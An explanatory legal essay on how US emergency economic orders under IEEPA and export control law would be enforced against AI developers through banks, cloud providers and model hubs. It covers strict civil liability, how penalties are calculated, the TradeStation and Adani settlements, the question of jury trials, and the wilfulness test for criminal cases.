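# Enforcing emergency economic restrictions on AI through cloud providers, banks and other intermediaries

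## What is an emergency economic order, and why do banks and cloud companies carry it out?

An emergency economic order is a directive in which the US president, having declared a national emergency, restricts or forbids dealings with foreign countries, companies or people. Its usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the main statute behind modern US sanctions. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under it by January 2024. Of these, 39 were still in force, the oldest declared after the seizure of US embassy staff in Iran in 1979. Presidents first used these powers against foreign states, and later against terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court.

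Government officials write and publish an emergency economic order, but companies carry out most of it. A bank declines the wire transfer, a shipping firm holds the parcel, or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) closes the account. Companies that carry, host, pay for or distribute other people's transactions are called intermediaries. AI developers depend heavily on them, since many rent the machines that train and run their models and sell access over the internet to customers they never meet. An IEEPA order against an AI developer would therefore take effect mostly through intermediaries.

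### From the declaration to the refused transaction

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter (IEEPA) requires the president to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president must then declare a national emergency over that specific threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. After that, the president may regulate or prohibit bank transfers in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and may block, regulate, compel, void or prohibit almost any dealing in property with such an interest. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) ended tariffs under IEEPA but left intact the powers to block and prohibit, which are the ones that matter for intermediaries.

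A recent example is *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), also known as Executive Order 14421, which President Trump signed on 26 August 2026. In it, he finds that the foreign supply of equipment for the high-voltage grid is a threat of this kind. His stated reasons are that the equipment might contain digital backdoors, and that data centres, AI and new factories have made the country more dependent on reliable electricity. The order prohibits anyone under US jurisdiction from buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced grid equipment in a transaction begun after 26 August.

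That prohibition applies only where the Secretary of Energy, after consulting several other departments, has determined that the equipment or its software comes from suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity", and that the transaction poses one of several listed risks, such as sabotage or remote interference. On the day of signing, a utility about to order a transformer could not know whether the ban covered that transformer, because the answer depends on the Secretary's determination. The order gave the Secretary 120 days to publish any implementing rules needed, a period that ends on about 24 December according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The Department of Energy spent September asking industry for comments.

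Private companies had reason to act sooner. Another law firm, Pillsbury, advised utilities, manufacturers, lenders and investors to start mapping their suppliers and installed equipment at once, and to rewrite project documents to specify who would pay for a delay or a replacement. A lender that follows this advice is enforcing the order before the agency has named any forbidden suppliers.

Once a prohibition is in force and its terms are settled, private parties have to carry it out themselves. According to public guidance from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers most sanctions, those who must comply include all US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and every company organised under US law, along with its foreign branches. Some programmes, including the Iranian one, also cover foreign subsidiaries.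 Foreigners elsewhere have a narrower duty not to cause, or conspire to cause, a US person to break sanctions. A bank has to recognise a prohibited payment and stop it without an official telling it to.

### What an order can forbid

The best-known restriction is blocking, or freezing property. Once OFAC adds a person or company to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), any US person who holds that party's property must immediately freeze it and report it to OFAC within 10 business days. The owner keeps title but cannot sell, move or use the property. "Property" includes intangible assets and contingent interests as well as money and goods.

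The SDN List also does not name every party it affects. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, any entity is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it. If two listed people each hold 25% of a company, its property is frozen even though the company itself is not listed. Screening, which compares customers' names with the list, will miss such a company. To catch it, the intermediary has to know who owns its customer, which "know your customer" (KYC) checks are meant to establish.

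An order can instead ban a kind of service to a whole country, whoever the customer is. The example closest to AI is OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024). It forbids US persons from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and design and manufacturing software, with some exclusions, such as for Russian entities that US persons own or control. According to OFAC's published notice, the underlying executive order of April 2022 barred whatever categories of services the Treasury might later name. OFAC named these in June 2024 without a new declaration of emergency. A president can thus let an agency decide later which services an order covers, which is much faster than starting again from a new finding.

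Blocking requires an intermediary to freeze property, while a service ban requires it to refuse business, usually with nothing to freeze. Under OFAC's guidance on parcels, for example, a shipper must keep a package in which a blocked person has an interest and may not return it to the sender. It may return a package if the only problem is that the address is in an embargoed territory.

The third form prohibits technology transactions, individually or as a class. In 2019, Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology, and delegated the resulting powers to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department (2024) finalized the procedure in a rule that took effect in February 2025. The Secretary can examine and prohibit deals involving technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's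 control or jurisdiction. The Secretary can also direct the "timing and manner" of ending those deals, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it. The grid order works in much the same way, except that the Secretary of Energy makes the determinations.

Commerce has also proposed a version for cloud accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the regulatory term for rented servers and storage, to verify their foreign customers' identities. It would also let the Secretary ban or limit accounts for specific foreign persons whom an investigation had linked to malicious cyber activity, or for foreign persons in a jurisdiction where such activity was common.

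### Licences and time to leave

Hardly any of these prohibitions are absolute, because the agency in charge can license exceptions. A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions go ahead without applying. OFAC grants a specific licence to a single applicant after considering the case.

General licences often give people time to end their dealings with a sanctioned party. When OFAC blocks a company, its customers and suppliers may have half-performed contracts and money in transit, and a wind-down licence lets them finish or unwind that business by a set date. OFAC's list of selected licences includes one from February 2026 for winding down dealings with Kovay Gardens, and another for entities blocked on 14 April. OFAC can also allow time by delaying the start of a prohibition. It signed the ban on cloud services to Russia on 12 June 2024, but the ban began on 12 September, which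 gave providers three months to work out which customers it covered. Under the grid order, the Secretary of Energy may phase in the removal of installed equipment, but must first consider reliability and whether secure replacements exist.

None of this is required, and blocking can take effect as soon as OFAC announces it. That lets the agency act faster but makes compliance harder for the intermediary. The provider that had three months to sort its Russian customers would instead have to sort them while already bound by the prohibition.

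### Which agency does what, and under which statute

OFAC writes the sanctions rules, keeps the lists of sanctioned parties, grants licences and imposes civil penalties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the technology-transaction powers under IEEPA and, separately, export controls. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations. A president can also assign an order to a department that doesn't normally handle sanctions, as happened when the Energy Department received an order covering the power grid.

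An order about AI could be issued under IEEPA or under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the basis for BIS's export controls. ECRA needs no declared emergency. It covers the export, re-export and transfer abroad of controlled items, together with lists of foreign persons and end uses that require a licence. IEEPA applies where there is a foreign interest in a transaction or in property, so it also covers payments and services in which no controlled item leaves the country. Before ECRA, presidents kept the export rules in force under IEEPA for nearly a quarter of a century (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Under ECRA, BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a stated item or activity. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds no direct counterpart at OFAC. The June 2026 order that took two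 Anthropic models offline was such a letter, issued under export control law and not under IEEPA. According to the same essay, BIS had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. BIS has since narrowed that exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November on the use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, and Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users. An intermediary faces similar consequences for breaching either statute. ECRA's list of unlawful acts, in the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. § 4819*, opens with almost the same words as IEEPA's (to violate,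 attempt, conspire or cause a violation), and the maximum penalties are close. Both statutes can also apply to the same product. In 2024, BIS restricted exports to Russia of the software for which OFAC was banning cloud services, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

### Why the work falls on intermediaries

The simplest reason banks and cloud companies carry out these orders is that sanctioned businesses depend on them. A sanctioned business can quickly change its name, address and nominal owners, but it still needs somebody to move its money and run its servers, and far fewer companies provide these services than use them. BIS made this argument about cloud providers in its 2024 proposal. Foreign hackers rent American servers under short-lived registrations, move to replacements once they have done their damage, and sometimes buy through foreign resellers that may keep no record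 of who the customer is. Investigators who arrive afterwards find very little, but the provider could have asked for identification when the account was opened.

Intermediaries are also easy for the government to find and question. IEEPA lets the president require anyone to keep full records of the transactions it covers, report on them under oath, and hand over contracts and letters. A US bank or cloud company cannot ignore a fine from Washington the way a foreign AI laboratory with no American staff or assets can, and it can owe a civil penalty even for a violation it did not know about.

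Besides imposing penalties, IEEPA shields anyone who relies in good faith on the statute, or on an order under it, from liability in court. A bank that is unsure about a customer may owe a penalty if it wrongly lets a payment through. If it wrongly refuses the payment in good faith, it can at least argue that the customer cannot recover damages. Refusing is therefore the cautious choice, and some lawful customers will lose their accounts along with the forbidden ones. These incentives are likely to produce a fair amount of such over-blocking.

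The method is also limited because it works only on people who need an American intermediary, or a foreign one that wants to avoid American penalties. Several companies and groups that commented on the early plans for the cloud rule warned that foreign customers might switch to providers based elsewhere.

### Where AI depends on them

An AI developer or user meets intermediaries along four routes, and an order could close any of them.

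Payment is the most familiar point of enforcement. AI developers use banks to pay for chips, electricity and staff, and they collect subscriptions through banks, card networks and app stores. If the US government put a developer on a sanctions list, banks would freeze its US accounts and its American customers would be forbidden to pay it.

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, and running it for the public takes many more machines for as long as the service lasts. Unless a developer owns its data centre, it rents this computing power and needs its cloud provider every hour of the day.

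Many users reach a model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the provider's servers, where the model runs, and returns the answers. In this case, the AI company is the intermediary. It can refuse an account, as a bank can, and a business that has built a product on the API loses its service if the company closes its account.

The last route is the distribution of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Most people get the files from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes weights and code. A hub can take a file down, but anyone who already has a copy and good enough hardware can keep running the model without the hub, the API or a rented server.

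## What does a company owe if it breaks an order without knowing?

A bank, cloud provider or model hub that accidentally handles a forbidden transaction can owe up to $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is more. Liability is strict, which means the government does not have to prove that the company knew about the prohibition or who its customer was. The penalty for an honest mistake is usually much lower than the maximum, because OFAC's formula sets lower penalties for companies that took reasonable care and reported themselves. But the maximum applies to each transaction, and it affects how companies treat customers they are unsure about.

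Strict liability follows from how Congress drafted IEEPA's penalty section. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023), 50 U.S.C. 1705, makes it unlawful to violate an order, regulation, licence or prohibition under IEEPA, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. Anyone who does any of these may owe a civil penalty, and the civil provision does not mention knowledge or intent. The criminal provision applies only to a person who acts "willfully", a word Congress did not include in the civil provision.

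The ban on causing a violation matters most to foreign companies. A foreign buyer that pays in dollars for Iranian gas may have no staff or property in the United States, but its payment passes through an American bank, which breaks the sanctions by processing it, so the buyer has caused a violation. By the same reasoning, a foreign reseller could be liable if it rented American servers and passed them on to a blocked AI laboratory.

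Some prohibitions include a knowledge test. The Iran sanctions rules, for instance, forbid sending goods to a third country if the exporter knows or has reason to know that they are meant for Iran. A president could write an AI order the same way, so that a cloud provider was liable only for what it knew or had reason to know. Without such wording, a company that didn't know it was breaking the order can still be penalized, though its ignorance affects the size of the penalty.

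### The maximum, and how long the risk lasts

The statute still gives the maximum as $250,000, but agencies must normally adjust their civil penalties for inflation every year. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised the figure from $368,136 to $377,700 in January 2025. It would normally have risen again in 2026, but the calculation uses the consumer price index for the previous October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics published none for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the Office of Management and Budget therefore told agencies in April 2026 to keep using the 2025 amounts.

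The alternative maximum, twice the value of the transaction, is higher only for transactions above $188,850. Below that, the maximum penalty is the same for a $20 subscription as for a $100,000 server contract.

The government has ten years from the latest date of a violation to start a civil case. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, OFAC can start one by sending a pre-penalty notice, which formally states that it intends to impose a penalty. Congress doubled the period from five years in April 2024, and OFAC extended its record-keeping period to ten years in March 2025 to match. A cloud provider that rents servers to a customer the order bars in December 2026 could therefore receive a notice in late 2036, and it must keep its records of the rental until then.

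Losing those records can lead to a separate penalty of up to $73,011. A company that fails to answer OFAC's demand for information can owe $29,150, or $72,876 if OFAC has reason to believe the transactions were worth more than $500,000. OFAC also fines companies for late reports, and adds $1,459 for every 30 days a report on blocked property is overdue, for up to five years. These sums are small for a bank, but a startup that has never employed a sanctions lawyer could easily miss the deadlines.

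### How OFAC sets the penalty

OFAC can close a case without a fine, either by sending a cautionary letter or by formally finding that a violation took place. If it does impose a fine, it starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily.

If the case is not egregious and the company reported itself, the penalty calculation starts from a base of half the value of each transaction, capped at $188,850 per violation. If OFAC found out some other way, the base is the "applicable schedule amount", a round figure that rises in steps with the value of the transaction. In an egregious case, the base is half the statutory maximum if the company reported itself and the full maximum if it did not.

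OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* set out the schedule. The amount is $1,000 for a transaction worth less than $1,000, $10,000 for one worth between $1,000 and $10,000, $25,000 for one worth between $10,000 and $25,000, and $50,000 for the next bracket. OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) tied the top amount, for transactions of $200,000 or more, to the IEEPA maximum, so it is now $377,700 and will rise with inflation.

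OFAC has a good deal of discretion in deciding which violations are egregious. Under its guidelines, it gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct. It also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the company's size and sophistication. OFAC is therefore likely to be less lenient with a large cloud provider that has a compliance department than with a small model hub that made the same mistake.

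Voluntary disclosure can also be difficult because the company has to report the violation before the government learns of it, and a report that someone else is required to file may arrive first. For example, if a blocked developer tries to pay its cloud bill, the developer's bank may stop the payment and report it to OFAC. The cloud provider may then have lost its chance at the discount before it knew anything was wrong.

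After setting the base penalty, OFAC adjusts it up or down using a list of general factors, including the company's compliance programme, its response after discovering the problem, its cooperation and its earlier record. OFAC generally reduces the penalty by 25 to 40% for a company that cooperated substantially but did not self-disclose, and by up to 25% for a first violation. It can also be more lenient if the violation came straight after it changed the rules or listed a new name, which would matter a great deal to a provider that unknowingly broke an order in the first days of an AI emergency. This may lower the penalty, but companies can't rely on it as a grace period.

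### TradeStation: a forgotten firewall

TradeStation, an online stockbroker based in Florida, broke sanctions without knowing it. Customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea used its mobile app to make 481 trades between June 2021 and June 2022 (OFAC 2026). The firm's checks should have stopped these trades. It screened customers against the SDN List every day and had two separate systems for blocking people by location.

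TradeStation used two systems to block users in sanctioned places. The outer one was a firewall that refused connections from internet addresses in those places. The inner one, a tool from another company, checked each user's address at login. In 2018 TradeStation introduced new mobile app software that ran on a server in the United States. The login tool then saw the server's address instead of the user's, so every mobile customer appeared to be in the United States. The firewall hid this problem until 21 June 2021, when an employee switched it off to install an update from the firm's cloud provider and forgot to switch it back on.

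TradeStation had two ways of noticing the problem, and both failed. It had built a tool that simulated login attempts from sanctioned countries, but its internet and cloud providers blocked these attempts before they reached its systems. The firm stopped using the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it. It also paid for a daily email listing the attempts that its location checks had blocked. An employee let that subscription lapse, and for more than eight months nobody in the compliance team acted on the missing emails.

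The trades were worth $4,442,645. TradeStation reported them itself and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, so the base penalty was half their value, $2,221,322. TradeStation settled for half of that, $1,110,661. OFAC counted the firm's size and technical sophistication against it, as well as its failure to close the gaps for about a year after receiving a cautionary letter about its location software. OFAC also took into account, in the firm's favour, its quick repairs, its cooperation and the tiny share of its business that the trades represented.

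Each violation carries a maximum penalty of at least $377,700, so TradeStation faced a total maximum of at least $181.7 million. It paid about 0.6% of that, which is mild by comparison, though less so given that the firm earned under $2,000 from the trades.

OFAC's decision not to call the case egregious is hard to derive from its formula. It found that TradeStation had "failed to exercise a minimal degree of caution or care", and it had already warned the firm once. A different official could plausibly have called that reckless. With the same disclosure, the base penalty would then have been half the maximum, or more than $90 million. A company deciding how much to spend on compliance cannot know in advance how OFAC will judge its mistakes.

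### Adani: ignoring the warning signs

Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, paid far more. According to OFAC's May settlement announcement (OFAC, 2026), the company bought 35 cargoes of liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader between November 2023 and June 2025. The documents gave the origin as Oman or Iraq, but the gas was Iranian. Adani had checked the sellers, ships and ship operators against the SDN List and found no matches, and nothing in the documents openly pointed to Iran.

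OFAC found that Adani had acted recklessly and had reason to know the gas was Iranian, but not that it actually knew. At least four times, people at Adani heard that outsiders suspected the trader's gas was Iranian. The first cargo was fully refrigerated propane, supposedly loaded at the Omani port of Sohar, which had no facilities for exporting gas in that form. The price was too low for gas from anywhere in the region except Iran. In February 2024 a bank held up a payment and asked whether the gas came from Iraq or Iran, then released the payment after the trader supplied more documents, which were apparently false. Adani seems to have thought that competitors were spreading the allegations and that valid-looking documents were enough.

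US banks processed 32 payments for these cargoes, worth $192,104,044. OFAC treated the banks' processing as the violation and Adani as having caused it. Because the case was egregious and Adani had not disclosed it before the government knew, the base penalty was the statutory maximum of $384,208,088, twice the value of the payments. OFAC then took off about 28% for a clean record, an expensive internal investigation and other mitigating factors, and settled with Adani for $275 million. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) described the settlement as OFAC's largest monetary penalty since 2023.

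Both companies claimed some form of ignorance, but TradeStation paid a quarter of the value of its forbidden transactions, while Adani paid 143% of the value of its own. For an intermediary, the practical difference is whether anything in its files should have made it suspicious. A cloud provider that screens a customer's name and finds no match has done roughly what Adani did. If that customer also keeps changing resellers, pays from unrelated accounts and uses far more computing power than its stated business needs, OFAC might ask why nobody looked further.

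### A worked example: twelve cloud invoices

Suppose a US cloud provider rents servers to an AI developer for a year and sends it twelve monthly invoices of $40,000, all of which the developer pays. Two people on the SDN List together own 60% of the developer, so the 50 Percent Rule blocked its property throughout, but the provider's screening missed their ownership.

If OFAC treats each invoice as one violation, the maximum penalty per invoice is the greater of $377,700 and twice the $40,000 transaction, so it is $377,700. In a non-egregious case, the base penalty per invoice is $20,000 if the company discloses the violation itself. If it doesn't, the base penalty is the schedule amount for a $40,000 transaction, which is $50,000. In an egregious case, the base penalty per invoice would be $188,850 with self-disclosure and $377,700 without.

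OFAC might instead treat the contract as a single transaction worth $480,000, or treat each day of service, worth about $1,315, as a separate violation. The table shows the total base penalty under each approach, before any adjustment.

| Type of case | One violation per invoice (12) | One violation for the whole contract | One violation per day (365) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | $240,000 | $188,850 | $240,000 |
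| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | $600,000 | $377,700 | $3,650,000 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | $2,266,200 | $480,000 | $68,930,250 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | $4,532,400 | $960,000 | $137,860,500 |

The single contract is worth $480,000, so the statutory maximum is twice that, $960,000, because this exceeds $377,700. Both base penalties for non-egregious cases are capped. One would be half the contract's value, or $240,000, but the guidelines limit it to $188,850 per violation. The other is set by a schedule, which has a maximum of $377,700.

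The same conduct and the same $480,000 in revenue can therefore produce a base penalty of between $188,850 and about $138 million. If the provider discloses a non-egregious case, the base penalty varies much less, because it depends mainly on the value of the business. In an egregious case, it depends almost entirely on the number of violations.

Section 1705 does not define what counts as one violation, and OFAC has counted in different ways. In the TradeStation case it counted trades, and in the Adani case it counted payments that went through US banks. When the investment firm GVA Capital failed to hand over all the records OFAC had subpoenaed, OFAC counted 28 months of delay as 28 violations, according to an article on Mondaq. That added $1,988,868 to a $214 million penalty for breaking the Russia sanctions.

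The most natural reading for a cloud contract is probably that each invoice counts as one violation, but OFAC is not bound by that reading. An AI company that sells API access would have a bigger problem, since one customer can send thousands of requests in a day. If each request counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would soon exceed the value of the company.

OFAC usually collects far less than these totals. In 2025 it settled with the online broker Interactive Brokers for $11.8 million, over services that, according to OFAC (2025), ran from July 2016 to January 2024. Lewis Brisbois' *OFAC Settles Broker-Dealer Sanctions Case With Minimal Fine* put the statutory maximum in that case at more than $5 billion. Such a large maximum gives OFAC a strong position in settlement talks, even if neither side expects the company to pay it.

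### Why refusing is the safer mistake

The law is much more lenient toward a company that wrongly refuses a transaction than toward one that fails to block a prohibited transaction. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), complying with an IEEPA order discharges a person from the obligation that the order prevented them from meeting, such as a bank's duty to pay out a deposit. The same provision gives a company that acted in good faith a defence if it wrongly cuts off a customer and the customer sues.

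How strongly this pushes a company to refuse customers depends on which penalty it expects. Suppose the cloud provider in the example makes a $12,000 profit on each $40,000 invoice, and OFAC discovers every violation. If the provider expects to be fined the $50,000 schedule amount, serving a doubtful customer is profitable as long as the chance that the customer is blocked is below 24%. If it has noticed warning signs, it has to consider the egregious maximum of $377,700 per invoice, which lowers the break-even chance to about 3%.

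Providers have more reason to drop small customers. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for API access, of which $10 is profit. The schedule amount is $1,000, so the break-even chance is 1%, and at the egregious maximum it is about one in 38,000. Checking the customer's background would also cost the provider more than the subscription earns, so closing the account is the obvious choice. Real companies are somewhat more willing to take risks than these figures suggest, because OFAC does not discover every violation. But the calculation also leaves out legal fees and damage to reputation, which make companies less willing.

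Blocking all 481 trades would have cost TradeStation less than $2,000 in revenue. It could have blocked many lawful customers as well and still lost less than the $1.1 million settlement cost it.

The good-faith protection has limits. A bank that freezes a payment because the customer shares a name with somebody on the SDN List is plainly trying to follow the order. It is less clear that the protection would cover a cloud provider that dropped all its Chinese customers because of an order against one Chinese laboratory, since the order did not require that. But a customer would have to sue to find out, and many cloud contracts let the provider suspend an account over legal concerns anyway.

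Suing the government is not promising either. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Challenge to OFAC Blocking Order* describes Rusaviainvest's challenge to an OFAC order that stopped the company from completing or recovering $1.4 million in wire transfers. A federal judge in New York found that OFAC had acted reasonably and within its powers, and had not denied the company due process.

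Strict liability by itself gives companies no reason to protect lawful customers. An intermediary that wrongly refuses customers loses only their business, while the customers bear most of the harm. The government could reduce over-blocking by publishing clear lists of targets, answering questions quickly and promising not to penalise careful companies in the first days of an order.

### When the order itself is unclear

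Under a strict liability rule, not knowing the facts, such as who owned a customer, is no defence to civil liability. A company may have a defence if it could not have known what the rule required, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires an agency to give fair notice of what a rule forbids before punishing anyone for breaking it.

Exxon Mobil got a sanctions penalty thrown out for lack of fair notice in *Exxon v. Mnuchin* (2019). In May 2014 it had signed eight documents with Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, and Rosneft's president, Igor Sechin, had signed for Rosneft. OFAC had blocked Sechin but not Rosneft, and US officials had said publicly that the sanctions were aimed at his personal wealth. OFAC fined Exxon $2 million in 2017, arguing that Exxon had received a service from a blocked person when Sechin signed. A federal judge in Texas found that neither the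 regulations nor OFAC's public statements had made that reading clear enough. OFAC had published an answer to a similar question about its Burma sanctions, but the judge did not think a company dealing with Russia had to apply it.

The company mostly lost in *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017). Epsilon, a California company, had sold car stereos to a distributor in Dubai that did most of its business in Iran, and OFAC fined Epsilon about $4 million for 39 shipments. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that OFAC did not have to prove that the stereos reached Iran, only that Epsilon had reason to know they were meant for Iran. The distributor's website gave it that reason. The court upheld OFAC's findings on 34 shipments and sent the other five back because OFAC had not properly explained why it dismissed evidence that those goods were for sale in Dubai.

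An AI order written in a few days could easily be vague enough for the Exxon defence. If it banned "support" for a foreign laboratory's models, a model hub might reasonably wonder whether hosting an old research paper with sample code counted. The defence would be weaker once OFAC had published an answer, and useless if the hub had asked OFAC directly and been told to stop. Exxon also waited more than five years from signing the documents to winning its case, and a company that wants to avoid such a delay will probably take the file down.

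### Whether a jury has to decide

OFAC investigates a company, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the penalty, all without a jury. The Supreme Court cast doubt on arrangements like this in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), when it ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in suits like those that English common-law courts heard, and the Court considered a case seeking fines for fraud to be a suit of that kind.

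Gracetown, a property manager in New York, has used this ruling against OFAC. OFAC fined it $7,139,305 for accepting 24 payments on behalf of a company that the sanctioned Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska ultimately owned, and for failing to report blocked assets (OFAC, 2025). Arnold & Porter's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC’s $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026) reports that the payments totaled $31,250. Gracetown calls its conduct a "negligent administrative oversight" and argues that it should have had a jury. It also argues that a penalty of more than 200 times the payments violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, and that OFAC wrongly refused it credit for disclosing the payments in 2022.

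The excessive-fines argument could matter a great deal to companies with many small customers, since the $377,700 maximum applies however small the transaction is. But Gracetown is not an ideal company to make the argument, because OFAC had explicitly told it beforehand that dealings with Deripaska were forbidden. A court could uphold the penalty without considering what a company that had no warning should owe.

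In June 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the effect of *Jarkesy*. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes how phone companies challenged fines from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) over their handling of customers' location data. The Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC because its fines are not binding on their own. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has to prove the case from the beginning before a jury. In the meantime, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the company.

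It is unclear whether OFAC's penalties fit this description. Under 31 C.F.R. § 525.701, which covers the Burma sanctions, OFAC may "impose monetary penalties" and refer cases to the Justice Department "for administrative collection". If that means the government can take the money without a trial, OFAC looks more like the SEC, which could garnish wages and deduct penalties from tax refunds. If the government has to sue and a jury considers the facts afresh, OFAC looks more like the FCC.

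OFAC can also argue that sanctions cases involve "public rights," which Congress can let agencies decide without a jury. This may well be the government's strongest argument, because sanctions restrict dealings with foreigners and the Supreme Court has listed foreign commerce among the traditional examples of public rights. Appeals courts have disagreed about how to apply this exception, as the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) shows. Some ask whether the agency is enforcing a new kind of duty or repackaging an old type of lawsuit. Under that test, courts have let agencies impose fines over hazardous air cargo and nursing-home standards, and a sanctions ban seems closer to those than to fraud. Others look at whether the government has historically handled the subject without courts.

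A connection to one of the listed subjects does not always allow an agency to impose penalties through its own proceedings. Immigration is on the same list as foreign commerce, but a federal appeals court ruled that the Labor Department could not penalise Sun Valley Orchards, a farm that employed foreign workers on temporary visas, in this way. The court thought the claims, about the housing and kitchen access the farm had promised, were too much like an ordinary breach-of-contract suit.

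The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. The docket for *Department of Labor, et al., Petitioners v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026) shows that the Court heard argument on 10 November, and it had not ruled by late that month. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine for law* (2026) reports that the justices seemed divided. A broad ruling for the Labor Department would make OFAC's position much safer. If the farm wins, companies will have a better argument that OFAC must also go to court, although the government could reply that a sanctions order has no equivalent in contract law.

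Companies would still be strictly liable if they had a right to a jury. The jury would consider whether the company had carried out a forbidden transaction, and a company that admitted doing so by accident would still lose. But the right would make penalties slower and more expensive for the government to obtain, since Justice Department lawyers might have to prove hundreds of transactions in court. Companies could then hold out for smaller settlements, and OFAC might pursue fewer minor cases.

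## When does a violation become a crime?

Unlike civil liability, criminal liability under IEEPA requires wilfulness, which in practice means knowing that the conduct is illegal. Under 50 U.S.C. 1705, the maximum penalties are a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The limit on fines gives large companies little protection, because prosecutors can charge several violations separately and a general sentencing statute lets a court fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the crime, if that is more.

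ECRA's criminal provision, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also requires wilfulness and sets the same maximum penalties, so an executive would face much the same test if BIS issued an AI order.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Under the usual test of wilfulness, set out in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew of the specific rule he broke. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who sold guns without a federal licence, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the licensing rule. He had used other people to buy the guns and promised them that he would file off the serial numbers, which showed that he knew he was breaking the law. The Department of Justice's *NSD Enforcement Policy for Business Organizations* (2023) applied the same test to sanctions and export cases.

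A cloud sales manager who knows that the government has barred a customer and serves it anyway can be guilty of a crime without having read the order. A manager who honestly misreads the order as not covering resellers is not guilty, even if the mistake was careless, but the company would still owe a civil penalty.

Prosecutors also have to show that the manager knew the relevant facts, such as who the customer was. They can do this by showing that the manager believed the customer was probably a barred laboratory and deliberately avoided finding out, which courts call wilful blindness. Recklessness is not enough, so OFAC's finding that Adani had reason to know its gas was Iranian would not by itself support a conviction.

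Section 1705 also covers people who attempt or conspire to commit a violation, or who aid one. Conspiracy requires an agreement to break the order, not a completed violation, so prosecutors can charge it even if a bank stops the payment. An engineer who knowingly helps a barred customer move its work to an account in another name could be guilty of aiding the violation, even without dealing with the customer directly. The engineer's employer can be guilty too, because federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

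A criminal case requires much stronger proof than a civil one. Prosecutors must convince every juror beyond a reasonable doubt, including about what the defendant knew. In a civil case, a court reviewing OFAC's decision mainly asks whether the evidence reasonably supports it.

### Advice, an exchange and a piece of software

Giving technical advice can be enough to bring a criminal sanctions case, as Virgil Griffith's prosecution shows. Griffith, an American cryptocurrency expert, spoke at a conference in North Korea in April 2019 about how the country could use blockchain technology (the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) to launder money and evade sanctions. US persons need a licence from OFAC to export services to North Korea, and prosecutors treated his advice as a service. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea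 In Evading Sanctions*, he also answered questions from people he understood to work for the North Korean government, and later tried to recruit other Americans.

It was fairly easy to prove that Griffith knew this was illegal, because the State Department had refused him permission to travel. Van Voris (2022) reported that colleagues and family had also tried to dissuade him, and that he told the court he had "arrogantly and erroneously" thought he knew better. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA and received 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide when a talk about a widely known technology becomes a service. An AI researcher who advised a blocked laboratory on training a model might still argue that the advice was not a service, though advice tailored to the laboratory would be hard to distinguish from Griffith's.

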